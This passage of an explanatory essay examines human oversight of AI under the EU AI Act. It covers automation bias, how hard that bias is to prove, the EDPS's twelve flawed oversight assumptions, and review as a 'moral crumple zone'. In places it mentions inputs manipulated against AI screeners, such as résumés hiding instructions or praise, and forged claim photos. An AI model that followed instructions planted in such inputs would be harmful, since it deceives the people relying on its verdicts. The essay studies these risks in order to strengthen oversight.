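Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers share the duty. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. They argue that if automation bias is important enough for Article 14 to mention, this competence and training should cover how to deal with it. That reading is plausible, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, so other readings are possible. Lawmakers also discussed giving deployers more responsibility for oversight, but left this out of the final version of Article 14.

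A provider that fears a penalty may also overcorrect. It could make the system express more doubt so that reviewers overrule it more often. The extra mistakes would then harm the deployer, and some people would lose out because a reviewer had wrongly rejected a correct answer.

Automation bias is also hard to prove. If a recruiter invites an applicant whose résumé contained a hidden instruction, that one decision is rarely enough to tell whether the recruiter followed the AI's recommendation without thinking or simply liked the applicant. Researchers usually establish a bias from many decisions in an experiment, and recreating the recruiter's working conditions afterwards would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewers knew about the bias or how quickly they made decisions. Speed alone would be weak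 evidence, as the experiment with fake claim photos suggests.

The right decision may also be unclear. In an example Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a provider treats hiring as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. An employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the hiring is unfair under the provider's rule. The employer may still consider the process fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistics.

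Automation bias is easier to test for with manipulated inputs, because a planted forgery has a known right answer. An employer could randomly assign some reviewers to see the forgery with the AI's verdict and others to see it without. If 30% of the first group and 60% of the second caught it, that would be good evidence of automation bias, provided that enough reviewers took part.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers will require anything so costly. They propose instead that the technical standards for the AI Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The requirements could then change as evidence improves, but companies would be less certain what they have to do.

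### Twelve assumptions about human oversight

The EDPS's 2025 paper criticises 12 common assumptions about automated systems, the people who oversee them and how the two interact. The table gives the paper's examples for five of these assumptions.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed an algorithm's risk score. |
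| Reviewers have the authority to decide | In 2020 a British exam algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used it. |
| Reviewers can override the system in practice | Polish job advisers could change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but had heavy workloads and little training. Some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. |
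| Reviewers are able to step in | The safety driver of a self-driving Uber car was watching television on her phone when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018. |
| Reviewers have suitable intentions | Many Australian welfare staff processed automated debt notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. |

The paper also rejects the beliefs that systems will hand over unusual cases, that explanations reliably improve oversight, and that human review can make up for a defective system. The EDPS chose its examples to illustrate its points, so they don't show how often oversight fails. But they do show that a reviewer may recognise a problem and still be unable to act on it, which most of the experiments on catch rates don't measure.

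The EDPS draws on earlier research to list four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the system's decisions, the authority to overrule it and intentions that suit the role. To meet these conditions, the EDPS recommends fair working conditions, enough time for each review and a workplace where nobody fears punishment for overruling the system. Training should include examples of the system's failures, which some research has found to reduce automation bias.

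Reviewers' intentions can be hard to change. The EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests before fairness. This may be less of a problem for fraud, because the company usually wants its reviewers to catch it. An hourly target for claims processed could still push reviewers the other way, as Australia's targets did.

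The EDPS also recommends clear screens, explanations, regular external audits, second reviewers and ways for affected people to report errors. When there are too many decisions to review, it suggests checking a sample, with more scrutiny of high-risk or low-confidence cases. However, a sample weighted towards low-confidence cases would tend to miss successful forgeries.

Two of its other proposals, simulated anomalies (a kind of seeded test) and standard measures of oversight performance, are more promising against manipulation. The standard measures would let regulators compare organisations, and the EDPS says they are urgently needed.

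### Is mandatory review worth having if it catches little?

Supporters of mandatory review can argue that it does more than catch errors. A person who loses a job or is refused a loan needs somebody who can explain the decision, consider new evidence and reverse the decision if necessary. If software flags an Uber driver for fraud, the driver might be able to show that a road closure explains an unusual route. The reviewer doesn't have to spot the mistake unaided, because the driver supplies the missing information. The organisation can also use these appeals to find errors that affect many people.

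A right to contest decisions helps only people who know that something has gone wrong. If an applicant gets an interview by hiding praise in a résumé, the person who would otherwise have got it will probably never find out. An appeal also does little good if the reviewer lacks the time to consider it or the power to change the result.

The EDPS warns that relying on people as the final safeguard can make defective systems seem acceptable, and that organisations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect staff to catch its mistakes. It would rather reject some systems outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, than have people supervise them.

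There is a strong case for mandatory review of decisions that go against someone, even if reviewers catch few errors by themselves. The case is much weaker for manipulated inputs, which usually lead to decisions in the sender's favour, so nobody appeals. A company that presents its reviewers as a defence against fraud should be able to say what share of manipulated inputs they catch.

The other objection is that review shifts blame to the reviewer. The researcher Madeleine Elish, whom the EDPS cites, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because blaming the person nearest the technology protects its reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. In the fatal Uber crash, US investigators found that the safety driver had been too distracted to react in time, but also that Uber's system hadn't done enough to keep her watching.

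Articles 14 and 26 place these duties on providers and deployers, not on individual reviewers. An employer might still discipline a reviewer for missing something, but that would often be unfair. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, for example, so punishing one of them would mean punishing a common mistake. The EDPS recommends looking first at the causes the organisation controls, such as too many alerts or unclear procedures.
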